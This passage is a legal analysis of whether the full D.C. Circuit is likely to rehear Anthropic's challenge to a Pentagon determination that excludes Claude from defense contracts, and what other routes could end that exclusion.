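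Under the federal rules, a full appeals court may rehear a case if the panel's decision conflicts with precedent from that court, the Supreme Court or another appeals court, or if the case raises a question of exceptional importance. Anthropic also cites the conflict with Judge Lin's ruling, which is a weak ground because she sits on a district court and was applying a different definition. Importance is a stronger ground. Section 1327 sends every case of this kind to the D.C. Circuit, so no other appeals court can disagree with the panel. Because the Supreme Court often waits for such a disagreement before taking a case, the full D.C. Circuit may be the only court likely to correct a mistake.

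Morse expects a rehearing because in three major cases since 2018, he writes, the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favored the executive. Other recent votes also support his expectation. In 2025 a panel lifted an injunction that had limited the Trump administration's attempt to shrink the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and vacated the panel's decision, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *D.C. Circuit Grants Rehearing En Banc in NTEU v. CFPB*. Judges Katsas and Rao had formed the majority on that panel too. In June 2026 a majority of the eligible judges voted to rehear another case involving the president, according to the order in *In re Donald J. Trump* (2026).

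That order lists eleven judges, seven of them appointed by Democratic presidents. Judge Henderson, a Republican appointee, has already rejected the majority's reading of section 4713. Former CIA director Leon Panetta, former national security officials and Catholic theologians backed Anthropic in urging the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

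Morse's prediction is reasonable, but a pattern in a few cases is modest evidence for it. The court rehears very few cases each year, and judges who would rule against the president in a dispute over a domestic agency may be less willing to tell the military which software to accept during a war. Even Judge Henderson agreed in April that the balance of harms favored the Pentagon.

If the D.C. Circuit voted to rehear the case, the determination that keeps Claude out of Pentagon contracts would stay in force unless the full court suspended it or eventually ruled for Anthropic. The court normally vacates a panel's judgment when it grants rehearing, but that would not lift the exclusion, which comes from the determination. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic will have 90 days to ask the Supreme Court to review it.

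Hegseth could also end the exclusion at any time by changing or withdrawing the determination in writing. Section 4713 requires him to review it every year, so the first review is due by March 2027. Congress could ban designating companies for refusing contract terms, as the defense bill pending in July would, but the ban would help Anthropic only if it applied to determinations already in force.
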